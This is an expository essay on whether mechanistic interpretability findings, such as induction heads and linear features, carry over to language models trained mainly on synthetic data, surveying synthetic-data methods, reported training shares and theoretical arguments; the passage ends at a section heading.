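# Will interpretability findings transfer to language models trained mainly on synthetic data?

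## What an interpretability finding is and what its transfer would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability research examines the numbers inside such a network to work out which computations produce its output. Most of the field's findings come from models trained on human writing, such as web pages, books and computer code. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which is text that a model or a program produced, and some models are trained mostly on it. Researchers don't yet know whether the structures found in the older models also form in these newer ones.

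### How a language model computes

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how little probability the network gave to the token that followed, and the training procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of parameters to lower the loss. Nobody programs the steps the network uses to make a prediction. A mechanism inside the finished model is there because it helped to predict the training text, or as a by-product of something that did, so training on different text could change the mechanism.

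Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. The values it computes on a given input are its activations. MLP blocks update the vector at each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across the current and earlier positions, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Some of the head's matrices determine the weights by comparing a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position it could attend to, and the rest determine what the head copies.

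Researchers describe the content of activations in terms of features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, treated a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Such a direction is a weighted combination of neurons that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often a neuron responds to several different things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The essay attributes such neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons and so represents more features than it has neurons. Features and the weights that connect them form a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. In language models, circuits are often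 made of attention heads, and one of the most closely studied circuits has two.

### The induction head

When a token A that was followed by token B earlier in a text appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B will come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) illustrated this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before a Mrs Potter appears. Once induction heads had formed, the model wrongly predicted "Dursley" after the third "Mrs", and its loss at that point went up. Its loss went down on the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage.

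In the small models that Olsson and colleagues analyzed, the computation uses two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at B also carries the information that A preceded it. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches the key at B, because that key encodes "preceded by A". The head therefore attends to B and copies it, which raises B's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability).

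The induction head cannot do this without the previous-token head. A head computes each attention weight from only two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to, and B by itself contains no information about what came before it. Single-layer transformers therefore don't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the preceding token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With that change, a single-layer model showed the sharp improvement in using its context that ordinary single-layer models never show.

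The formal definition of an induction head specifies its behaviour but not the wiring that produces it. The test input is a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens have to be random because, on ordinary prose, a head might favour a plausible next word for some unrelated reason.

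Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching score as an average. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, the score of head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{PS}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_h\big(i,\; i-(n-1)\big),$$

where $\alpha_h(i,j)$ is the attention weight that the head gives from position $i$ to position $j$. With $n=50$, the usual choice, position 51 repeats position 1, and the formula looks up the weight on position 2, the token that came next the first time. A head that always put its whole weight there would score 1.

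The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, not what the head then does. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but lower the logit of the token they attend to, so they are not induction heads. The copying measure counts only a head's direct effect on the output. One head in a 40-layer model, which helps to translate between English, French and German, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, probably because later layers still have to process its output. Some heads that do prefix matching on real text also get anomalously low scores for it if the experimenter leaves out the special token that marks the start of a sequence.

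### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe, one of three other techniques that recur in this literature, is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a model's activations to read off some property of the input. For the induction circuit, one could fit a probe to identify the preceding token from the vector at each position. The probe should fail below the layer of the previous-token head and succeed above it. Success would show that the information is present, but not that any later component uses it.

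Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal value. The researcher replaces that value with the one from a different run and observes how the output changes. For example, one run has the sequence A B ... A, and a second has another token, C, in place of the first A. The researcher copies the previous-token head's output at B from the second run into the first. B is then labeled "preceded by C", so the induction head's query no longer matches it. If the account of the circuit is right, the model should predict B less strongly.

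In a replication printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the loss increase from deleting each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact A B ... A matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. The textbook description therefore covers about three quarters of what an induction head contributes, in about the most favourable setting available.

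Sparse autoencoders are a response to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will represent one feature, since single neurons do not. Anthropic's running collection of interpretability work, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an early result from October 2023 that found a large number of interpretable features in a one-layer transformer.

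An interpretability finding is usually several claims about a particular trained model, some better supported than others. The existence of induction heads is about as well established as anything in the field, but their function is less certain. Olsson and colleagues proposed that they account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When they deleted heads one at a time from small attention-only models, they found that nearly all of that drop depended on induction heads. They did not have this evidence for their largest models and relied on correlation instead. Aoyama and colleagues report that Yin and Steinhardt have since credited a different set of heads with learning from worked examples in a prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), however, defends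 a central role for induction heads, as its title indicates. Finding induction heads in a model trained on synthetic text would show that the claim about their existence transfers, but would leave their function as uncertain as before.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues used the term "universality" for the expectation that findings will carry over, meaning that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They offered it as a speculation and described their evidence as anecdotal. Curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, had appeared in four different image architectures. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet, though both datasets consist of photographs.

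They also say that correlation between units in two networks isn't enough to demonstrate this properly, since a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body are different features but will fire together on most pictures of dogs. A researcher would have to characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

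Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, the field could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it across models. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others from scratch. They thought the study of circuits could survive even if universality failed completely, but with much smaller ambitions.

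### Changing the data and nothing else

To ask whether a finding generalises, we have to say what varies between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance $m_{A,\theta,D}$ by its architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ and training dataset $D$. The initial parameters are the random numbers from which training starts. Two runs that differ only in these numbers are said to use different random seeds.

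In this notation, the question about synthetic data compares $m_{A,\theta,D}$ with $m_{A,\theta,D'}$, where $D$ is human text, $D'$ is mainly synthetic, and $A$ and $\theta$ are held fixed. Real models rarely come in such pairs. A model with a largely synthetic training set usually also differs from its predecessors in size, design and much else, so a difference between their circuits can't simply be attributed to the data. And because a change of seed alone can alter where a circuit forms, a difference between models trained on $D$ and $D'$ means little until one knows how much circuits vary between seeds.

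### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Trott's paper centres on a further difficulty, which is deciding what would make a circuit in one model the "same" as a circuit in another. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so we generally shouldn't expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two separately trained models. Trott proposes five axes on which circuits might correspond, and names induction heads as a promising case that corresponds on four of them.

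Transfer requires at least functional correspondence, which means that some component in each model does the same job, wherever it is located. Induction heads correspond in this sense if they score high on prefix matching and copying. In a replication that appears with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum applied their criterion to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two model families from different developers.

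Developmental correspondence concerns when a mechanism appears during training. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads appeared abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, as the loss curve showed a visible bump. Aoyama and colleagues found that this timing depends on batch size (the number of sequences the model processes per update) and context length (the length of those sequences), but that model size has no significant effect. A comparison of timing across datasets therefore has to keep batch size and context length fixed to isolate the effect of the data.

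On the positional axis, the claim is that circuits sit at a similar depth, either in the same layer or at the same fraction of the way through the network. Trott, citing Olsson and colleagues, says induction heads have similar relative positions, but the appendix to the Olsson paper shows more variation. Induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models, whereas most of them form in the first half of the network in the 24-layer and 40-layer models. Relative depth may well stay the same when the architecture does, which is the case that matters here. Trott's measurements of previous-token attention across seeds of the Pythia models suggest some caution even then, since they show more regularity in when previous-token heads form than in where.

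Relational correspondence means that a component interacts with the same other components in both models. An induction head reads the output of a previous-token head, and Trott counts this relation as shared by definition. That seems too quick, because the definition in use is behavioural. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also contains induction heads that work differently. For these, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both kinds of head would score well on a random-token test, so they match in function even though their relations to other heads differ.

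The last axis is configurational correspondence, where a function goes with a particular region or geometric arrangement of the weights or activations. Trott leaves this axis out when he lists what induction heads satisfy. One candidate comes from the small models that Olsson and colleagues had reverse-engineered, where every induction head had a copying matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues (it tends to promote the token it reads) and a matching term, running through the previous-token head, that also had mostly positive eigenvalues. But this pattern is a signature of the mechanism and doesn't indicate which region of weight space the mechanism will occupy.

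In Trott's view, only the functional axis is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other axes strengthen the case for calling them the same circuit, and they make a negative result more informative. A model trained on synthetic text might form its induction heads later, form fewer of them, or form them by the GPT-2 route, and saying only that it "has induction heads" would leave out these differences.

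The induction head is an easy case for transfer. As Trott points out, it deals with tokens as such, and copying earlier tokens obviously helps a model predict the next one. A feature for sarcasm has no comparably direct link to the training objective. If induction heads transfer to models trained on synthetic text, it doesn't follow that much else will.

### Method, finding and tool

People who ask whether interpretability "transfers" can mean at least three things, and the answers can come apart.

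A method transfers if the same technique gives valid results when applied to a new model. A finding transfers if the same mechanism appears in the new model, possibly in a different place. A tool is something a researcher fits on one model, such as a probe, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or a direction that steers the model's output when added to its activations. It transfers if it works on another model with little or no refitting.

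A method can transfer to a model even when the finding does not. The prefix-matching score is valid on a one-layer transformer, for example, but no head there qualifies as an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues found that some training data also produce deeper models with no qualifying heads. If the test is sound, a researcher who runs it on a synthetically trained model and finds nothing has still learned something true about that model.

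A finding can transfer between models even when the tools built on it do not. Lieberum identified likely induction heads, including head 20 of layer 21 in the largest GPT-2 and head 0 of layer 12 in a GPT-Neo model. Both models share the mechanism, or at least the behaviour, but a monitoring program hard-coded with the GPT-2 location would check the wrong head in GPT-Neo. Probes and dictionaries have the same problem, though it is harder to see, because two separately trained models can represent the same property along different directions.

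Methods can also fail when the mechanism is present. The missing start-of-sequence token is a small example, and the eigenvalue test is a bigger one. Olsson and colleagues could apply the test to attention-only models, but it is much harder to use on models with MLP blocks. It also relies on a match that runs through a previous-token head, so it would presumably miss GPT-2's position-shifting heads.

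A tool can transfer even when the finding does not. A probe detects whether some information is present in a model, regardless of how the model computed it. If two models stored the identity of the preceding token along the same direction but computed it with different circuits, a probe fitted on one would work on the other, but its success would not be evidence of a shared mechanism.

Which kind of transfer matters depends on the purpose. Someone who keeps a library of probes for monitoring deployed models needs the tools to transfer, while the universality hypothesis is about whether findings transfer. An auditor who is willing to start again with each model needs only the methods to transfer.

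### Starting again with every model

That last position is the basis of an objection to the whole inquiry. Researchers are automating the search for circuits, and if software can quickly find the circuits in a new model, it may not matter whether findings from an older model transfer to it.

Trott replies that a theory of generalisability, which states what makes two models alike or different, is a mark of scientific progress as well as a way to save labour. He adds that automated methods would produce a vast number of descriptions of individual models, and that researchers would need a vocabulary such as the five axes to say how those descriptions agree and differ.

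Both replies are reasonable, but they defend the value of a theory and mostly don't answer the practical point, so an auditor with a reliable automatic tool could ignore them. A stronger reply is that the objection assumes methods transfer. Running the same software on every model helps only if it gives valid results on every model, and researchers developed and checked their techniques largely on models trained on human text. The amount of computation is also a problem. Olsson and colleagues note that the computation needed to delete every attention head in turn grows as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, faster than the model itself, because larger models have more heads and each trial requires more computation. This helps to explain why they ran more than 50,000 deletions on small models and had no full set for the large ones. Knowing in advance which mechanisms to expect, and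 roughly at what depth, would reduce the computation the search needs.

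## Records and measurements of synthetic training data

To compare a model trained on human text with one trained mainly on synthetic text, researchers need some idea of what the synthetic text is. Developers use "synthetic" for several kinds of material that have little in common except that no person wrote them, and it is often hard to find out how much of this material a given model was trained on.

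### Kinds of synthetic data

A model (the generator) makes rephrased text by rewriting an existing document. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*, had language models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions and mathematical word problems. The generator keeps the page's subject matter but supplies its own wording and layout. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) describes rephrasing as the dominant approach of that year. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the claim, but the sizes of the public datasets also support it.

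Text generated from scratch has no source document. The developer gives a model a topic or a prompt, and the model writes from what it has learned. One example is Cosmopedia, a public dataset of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

Some datasets fall between paraphrases of existing text and text generated from scratch. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, made synthetic textbooks in two steps. A model read a web page and wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The web page supplied the topic, but the generator had to supply nearly everything else. One outline, about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, introduced the team's two main fields but then named a stadium and a league. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped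 Pretraining*, paired similar documents within a collection, trained a model to write one member of a pair from the other, and then used that model to generate text at scale. They report that the model does more than paraphrase, picking out a core concept in the original and building a new text around it.

Procedural data comes from a program or formal grammar, not a language model. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Pleias, cites the problem generator for the theorem-proving system Seed-Prover, which found over 230 million distinct geometry problems in a run of more than seven days.

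Instruction and reasoning traces are worked examples, usually written by a model, that might pair a request with a good answer or record each step of a solution. Developers at first used them mostly after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict tokens. Some now also use them in mid-training, a shorter stage with more carefully selected data, and the Vintage Data essay argues that the boundaries between stages are disappearing.

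In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text. It attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

### What counts as mainly synthetic

A model can be counted as trained on "mainly synthetic" data if models or programs generated more than half of its pretraining and mid-training tokens. Rephrased text, text written from scratch and procedural data all count as synthetic. Instruction and reasoning traces count if they were used in those stages, but not if the developer added them afterwards, because by then the model has already formed many of its basic mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues, for example, saw induction heads appear within the first few billion tokens.

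There are good reasons not to count a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning as synthetic data. The model samples them from its existing predictions, so training on them does more to change how likely its behaviours are than to expose it to a new kind of text. Counting them would also mean that every model with heavy reinforcement learning was trained partly on synthetic data, which would blur the contrast with human text.

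These choices can change a model's classification. About 40% of the training text for Arcee's Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, may be synthetic, but nearly all of that is rephrased existing text. Counting only text generated from scratch would put the figure close to zero. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the June 2026 technical report on the model of that name, describes a pretraining corpus with no text from language models, followed by thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on the model's own output. The model counts as a human-text model only when the classification leaves out reinforcement learning.

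Different kinds of synthetic data also affect interpretability differently. A rephrased page keeps most of the names and facts from the human-written original, so a model can form a feature for a particular city from much the same material, whereas the output of a grammar that generates brackets doesn't mention cities.

### The shares that developers report

Few developers state what share of their training data is synthetic. The stated share for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, is about 40%. DatologyAI says phi-4 also used the rephrasing approach. If the 40% excludes rewritten web pages, the full share would be higher and might exceed half.

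Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, sampled in proportion from a 20-trillion-token mix. If about 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into that mix, they made up about 40% of it, or nearly 7 trillion of the training tokens. The 40% is an inference, because the report does not state how much of the generated text went in.

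| Model or dataset | Synthetic text | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | About 400 billion tokens | About 40% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | Over 8 trillion tokens generated | Not stated; about 40% if all of it entered the mix once |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia, a dataset) | About 2 trillion rephrased tokens | Depends on the model that uses it |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Rephrased text, amount not given | Not stated |
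| SYNTH (Pleias, a dataset) | About 80 billion tokens | 100% for a model trained on it alone |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI) | None by choice | 0% of 30 trillion tokens, apart from AI text that the filters missed |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), Grok (xAI) | Use acknowledged, amount not disclosed | Not disclosed |

DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, GPT-5 and Grok among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it, but gives no quantities. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the synthetic share of a closed model's training data is 10% or 90%. SYNTH is the only entry clearly over the threshold, and it is small. Pleias built it from 56,000 Wikipedia articles using fine-tuned generators with 8 and 12 billion parameters.

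The synthetic share of a training set also doesn't show how much distinct synthetic text it contains. In one comparison, DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, 40% of them from Cosmopedia. The version it used has only about 27 billion tokens, so the model must have seen each one around 15 times. A model that drew the same 40% from a larger dataset would have seen more distinct text, with less repetition.

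A recent "human" corpus also contains an unknown amount of AI-generated text. Microsoft AI says only that it tries to remove such text, and its web data runs to September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reports finding no degradation from the AI text already in its own web corpus, which is reassuring about quality.

### Training on synthetic and natural text

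Kang and colleagues ran the largest of the controlled comparisons, with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. They compared natural text from unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with three types of synthetic text, all generated by the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbooks. Each type made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training text. They measured loss on 14 domains of English text and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

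To compare mixtures at different training lengths, they fitted a curve to each:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ and $\beta$ describe how the loss falls as $D$ grows, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

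Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss, especially at small data budgets. With a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at larger data budgets. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks stayed behind it.

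In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. This estimate is rough because no shares between 20% and 50% were tested. The extrapolations are even rougher. Kang and colleagues extend their curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times their longest run, and project a lower final loss for pure textbooks than for pure web text, although textbooks did clearly worse in the actual runs.

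Niklaus and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and scored them on 12 benchmarks instead of by loss. Their results look better for synthetic text. Models trained on the filtered web pages used as source material averaged 11.82, while models trained only on rephrased versions of those pages averaged between 12.32 for tutorials and 15.20 for math problems. DCLM, the best human web corpus in the comparison, scored 13.77, also below the math rephrasing. Adding human web text improved scores for all four formats, though math rose only from 15.20 to 15.31. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%, at least double the share that Kang and colleagues found best.

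Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of measures. Loss on human prose favours models trained on human prose, and question-answering benchmarks favour models trained on questions followed by answers. The table format of Niklaus and colleagues ends each document with a question and its answer. It raised the score on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.72 points over DCLM, but scored 7.66 against DCLM's 9.25 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with a closer match to the benchmarks' format.

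Many SQuAD answers appear word for word in the passage, so the model can copy them. The SQuAD result therefore still hints at in-context copying at least as strong as in web-trained models, though a benchmark score doesn't show which heads do the copying. Synthetic data also raised scores by about 5 points, far more than the 0.16 to 0.49 points by which they varied across 72 runs with different seeds. Runs with nearly equal scores could still have quite different circuits.

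The teams agree that using a very large model as the generator brings little benefit, but they differ on where the benefit of size stops. Niklaus and colleagues found that it stops at about 1 billion parameters for most prompts, while DatologyAI saw diminishing returns beyond 3 billion. Kang and colleagues found that 8 billion parameters worked better than 3 billion, but 70 billion worked no better than 8 billion. A synthetic corpus may therefore carry the patterns of quite a small model. Niklaus and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

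DatologyAI reports larger gains from its own rephrasing method, BeyondWeb. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data matched the accuracy reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset, which is a 7.7-fold speedup. The speedup over Nvidia's rephrased data was 2.7-fold. The second comparison is more informative because RedPajama is minimally curated, while BeyondWeb starts from selected high-quality pages. Some of the 7.7-fold speedup therefore comes from better source text.

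The experiment by Yang and colleagues removes a different confound, the knowledge of an outside model, because their generator learns from the same collection that it expands. With 3- and 6-billion-parameter models and up to a trillion training tokens, their method worked better than repeating the data and delivered up to 60% of the improvement available from 20 times more unique text.

### How generated text differs from human text

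Linguists describe vocabulary with a few standard measurements. In human writing, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1 (Zipf's law). The number of distinct words in a text of length $n$ grows roughly as $n^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ below 1 (Heaps' law). The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. One measure of nearby repetition is the share of words that also appear in a short window of text just before them.

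A generator that avoids rare words would thin the tail of the frequency curve and slow vocabulary growth. Most comparisons of human and machine writing use short samples, which contain too few rare words to show what has happened to the tail of a trillion-token corpus. The diversity ratio also falls as a text gets longer, so only samples of equal length are comparable.

Kang and colleagues counted token frequencies in pretraining data. Synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range of tokens than Common Crawl. Some tokens that were frequent in the test sets were rare or absent in some training sets, including the double line break, the Danish word "hvor" and the Turkish "dön", and models had a higher loss on them. The prompts used to generate the synthetic text may partly explain its narrower range, since one asked for "high quality English" whatever the original document contained. No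 dataset, including Common Crawl, covered everything. Common Crawl's token frequencies were the closest to those of the test sets, but it didn't produce the best models.

These counts ignore word order, so they don't measure nearby repetition, the property that matters most to an induction head. An example from Kang and colleagues shows that rephrasing can increase or reduce this repetition. A web page selling a cooling part for the Porsche 911 opens with the product's full name three times in a row, because the title, the navigation trail and a heading all contain it. The Wikipedia-style rewrite uses the name twice, in separate paragraphs. The question-and-answer version gives the full name once, but it repeats the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" nine times each, and its answers echo phrases from the questions. For example, the answer to a question about the original part's cooling area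 is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". All three texts contain something to copy, but in the web page it is boilerplate and in the question-and-answer version it is mostly the template.

Repetition between documents can be far more extreme. Niklaus and colleagues compared 10,000 math rewrites from each of several generators. Of those by Qwen 3, 7,619 opened with the word "Problem:", while those by SmolLM2 had 1,897 distinct openings. A measure of diversity within single texts would not detect this repetition, because none of the Qwen documents would look odd alone.

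In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each model, all of Qwen's texts had a complete problem and solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. Models trained on SmolLM2's data still performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the data's variety, but they also note that SmolLM2's own training included rewriting tasks, which could instead explain the gap. In a broader check, they found a correlation of only −0.29 between rigid formatting and benchmark performance.

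Kang and colleagues conclude that diversity alone doesn't explain which data work best, while Niklaus and colleagues rank diversity above adherence to the requested format. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the range of vocabulary and the second the range of templates. A corpus could keep nearly all its rare words and still begin three quarters of its documents the same way.

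### Whether future models will be mainly synthetic

The Vintage Data essay expects a switch to synthetic data and argues for it on the basis of both learning and data supply. The essay argues that web text teaches some basic reasoning badly, and cites experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu in which every architecture failed simple two-step inferences, even at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Generated exercises could teach such steps directly. Tramel, in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture at UC Berkeley, likewise argued that pretraining on web text alone is approaching its limits. *Phi-4*, a forum post on Microsoft's model, attributes the model's ability to its 50 types of synthetic dataset, though GPT-4o built those from human-written seeds.

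The record of wholly synthetic training is less encouraging. According to the essay, Microsoft's phi-1.5 and an open reproduction called Cosmo-1B were trained this way, but both teams soon returned to mixed data. The essay attributes this to crude pipelines and underestimated effort, and cites SYNTH as evidence that better pipelines can work. In the benchmark comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, however, SYNTH scored 10.03 against 13.77 for DCLM after a short training run. The essay's author would reply that standard benchmarks miss much of what users want. Pleias and DatologyAI each have an obvious stake in their own arguments.

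Microsoft AI rejects synthetic pretraining on principle, arguing that abilities learned by imitating another model lack the steerability and robustness that long reinforcement learning needs. By its own evaluations, its model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. This is good evidence that a developer could still build a capable model from human text in 2026. Microsoft AI reports no otherwise identical model trained on synthetic text, so the result is only weak evidence that synthetic text would have made the model worse. Kang and colleagues offer some independent support for caution. They found that, at a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic data less well than smaller ones.

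Overall, the experiments favour mixtures, and large developers have little reason to discard human text they already have. If the 40% estimate for Trinity Large is right, the model was still trained on about 10 trillion tokens from other sources, roughly 2,000 times as many as it took for induction heads to form in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. Finding familiar circuits in such a model would reveal little about synthetic text, because the human text in its training data could have produced them.

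## Theoretical arguments about what synthetic data should change

Theoretical arguments give some idea of what to expect inside a model trained only on generated text. They start from the training loss of a student model that learns from text generated by a teacher model.

### What the student learns to copy

Let $S$ be the distribution of texts in a synthetic corpus and $q_\theta$ the distribution that the student assigns to texts, given its parameters $\theta$. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log q_\theta(x)$ over texts $x$ drawn from $S$. It splits into two terms:

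$$H(S,q_\theta)=H(S)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(S)$ measures how unpredictable the corpus is and doesn't depend on the student. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $q_\theta$ equals $S$ and positive otherwise. The distribution of human writing appears in neither term. Training can reduce only the divergence, so with unlimited data and capacity the best possible student reproduces $S$ exactly.

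The teacher's raw distribution doesn't appear in it either, because the developer chooses the prompts and the sampling settings and usually filters the results. If $\pi(c)$ is the share of prompts of type $c$, $T_\tau(x\mid c)$ the probability that the teacher answers such a prompt with $x$ under the chosen settings, and $a(x)$ the probability that the filter keeps $x$, then

$$S(x)\;\propto\; a(x)\sum_c \pi(c)\,T_\tau(x\mid c).$$

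The same teacher can therefore give two students quite different targets, for instance if it is prompted to write textbooks for one and questions and answers for the other. If the corpus leaves out the prompts, the student's best prediction also depends on which prompt probably produced the text so far.

These arguments concern the student's output and don't determine its mechanisms. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) considers models with so many parameters that many different settings reach the lowest possible training loss. Because those settings have equal loss, the one that training reaches depends on biases in the training procedure. A student could in principle match the teacher's text perfectly using circuits that the teacher lacks. Predicting the student's circuits therefore also requires an assumption about which solutions training tends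 to find.

### Why most mechanisms should persist

Theoretical arguments usually assume that training finds whatever lowers the loss most. Generated text has grammar, repeats names and phrases, and states many of the same facts as human text, so mechanisms that lower the loss on one should mostly lower it on the other. For example, an induction head lowers the loss on a repeated name whether a person or a model wrote the text.

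*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason. It argues that the processes that produce text involve many distinct computations, so a model needs those computations to predict the text. In a synthetic corpus, the process is the teacher model, itself usually a transformer that learned from human text. If the teacher's induction heads helped to write a passage, a student with induction heads will predict that passage better. By the same reasoning, if the teacher does arithmetic by a rough shortcut, a student will predict the teacher's text better by learning that shortcut.

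Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* why models so often represent a concept as a direction. In their simplified account, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word concerns royalty but not the gender, which determines whether the word is "king" or "queen". The model assigns a vector $f(x)$ to each context $x$ and $g(y)$ to each token $y$, and its probability for $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$. A concept is linear if changing it alone always moves the token vector in the same direction, so that $g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})$ is parallel to $g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman})$.

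Jiang and colleagues' first proof of linearity requires the odds of a concept to be the same in every context that leaves it open. This is a demanding condition, and new data could fail to meet it. Their second proof is more useful here. It relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Suppose one context settles a concept as true and another settles it as false. In the first context, every token with the concept false should have probability zero. The model's formula for probabilities never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing apart the scores of the two tokens in each pair that differs in the concept. Gradient descent on a loss of this kind converges on the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Since the two contexts are the same for every pair, all the pairs converge on the same direction. The true probabilities hardly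 matter, and in simulations Jiang and colleagues found linear representations even when they generated the probabilities and the dependencies between concepts at random.

This is some reason to expect linear probing to work on synthetically trained models. It doesn't establish which concepts such a model will represent, or whether a probe fitted on another model will have the right direction in this one. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which capable models converge towards one representation of the world, would support stronger predictions. The theorem is also narrow, since it holds the context vectors fixed and covers only one part of next-token training. The full set of proofs assumes that every combination of concepts occurs in the training data, which is doubtful for text that has lost its rarer content.

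### Skills in order of frequency

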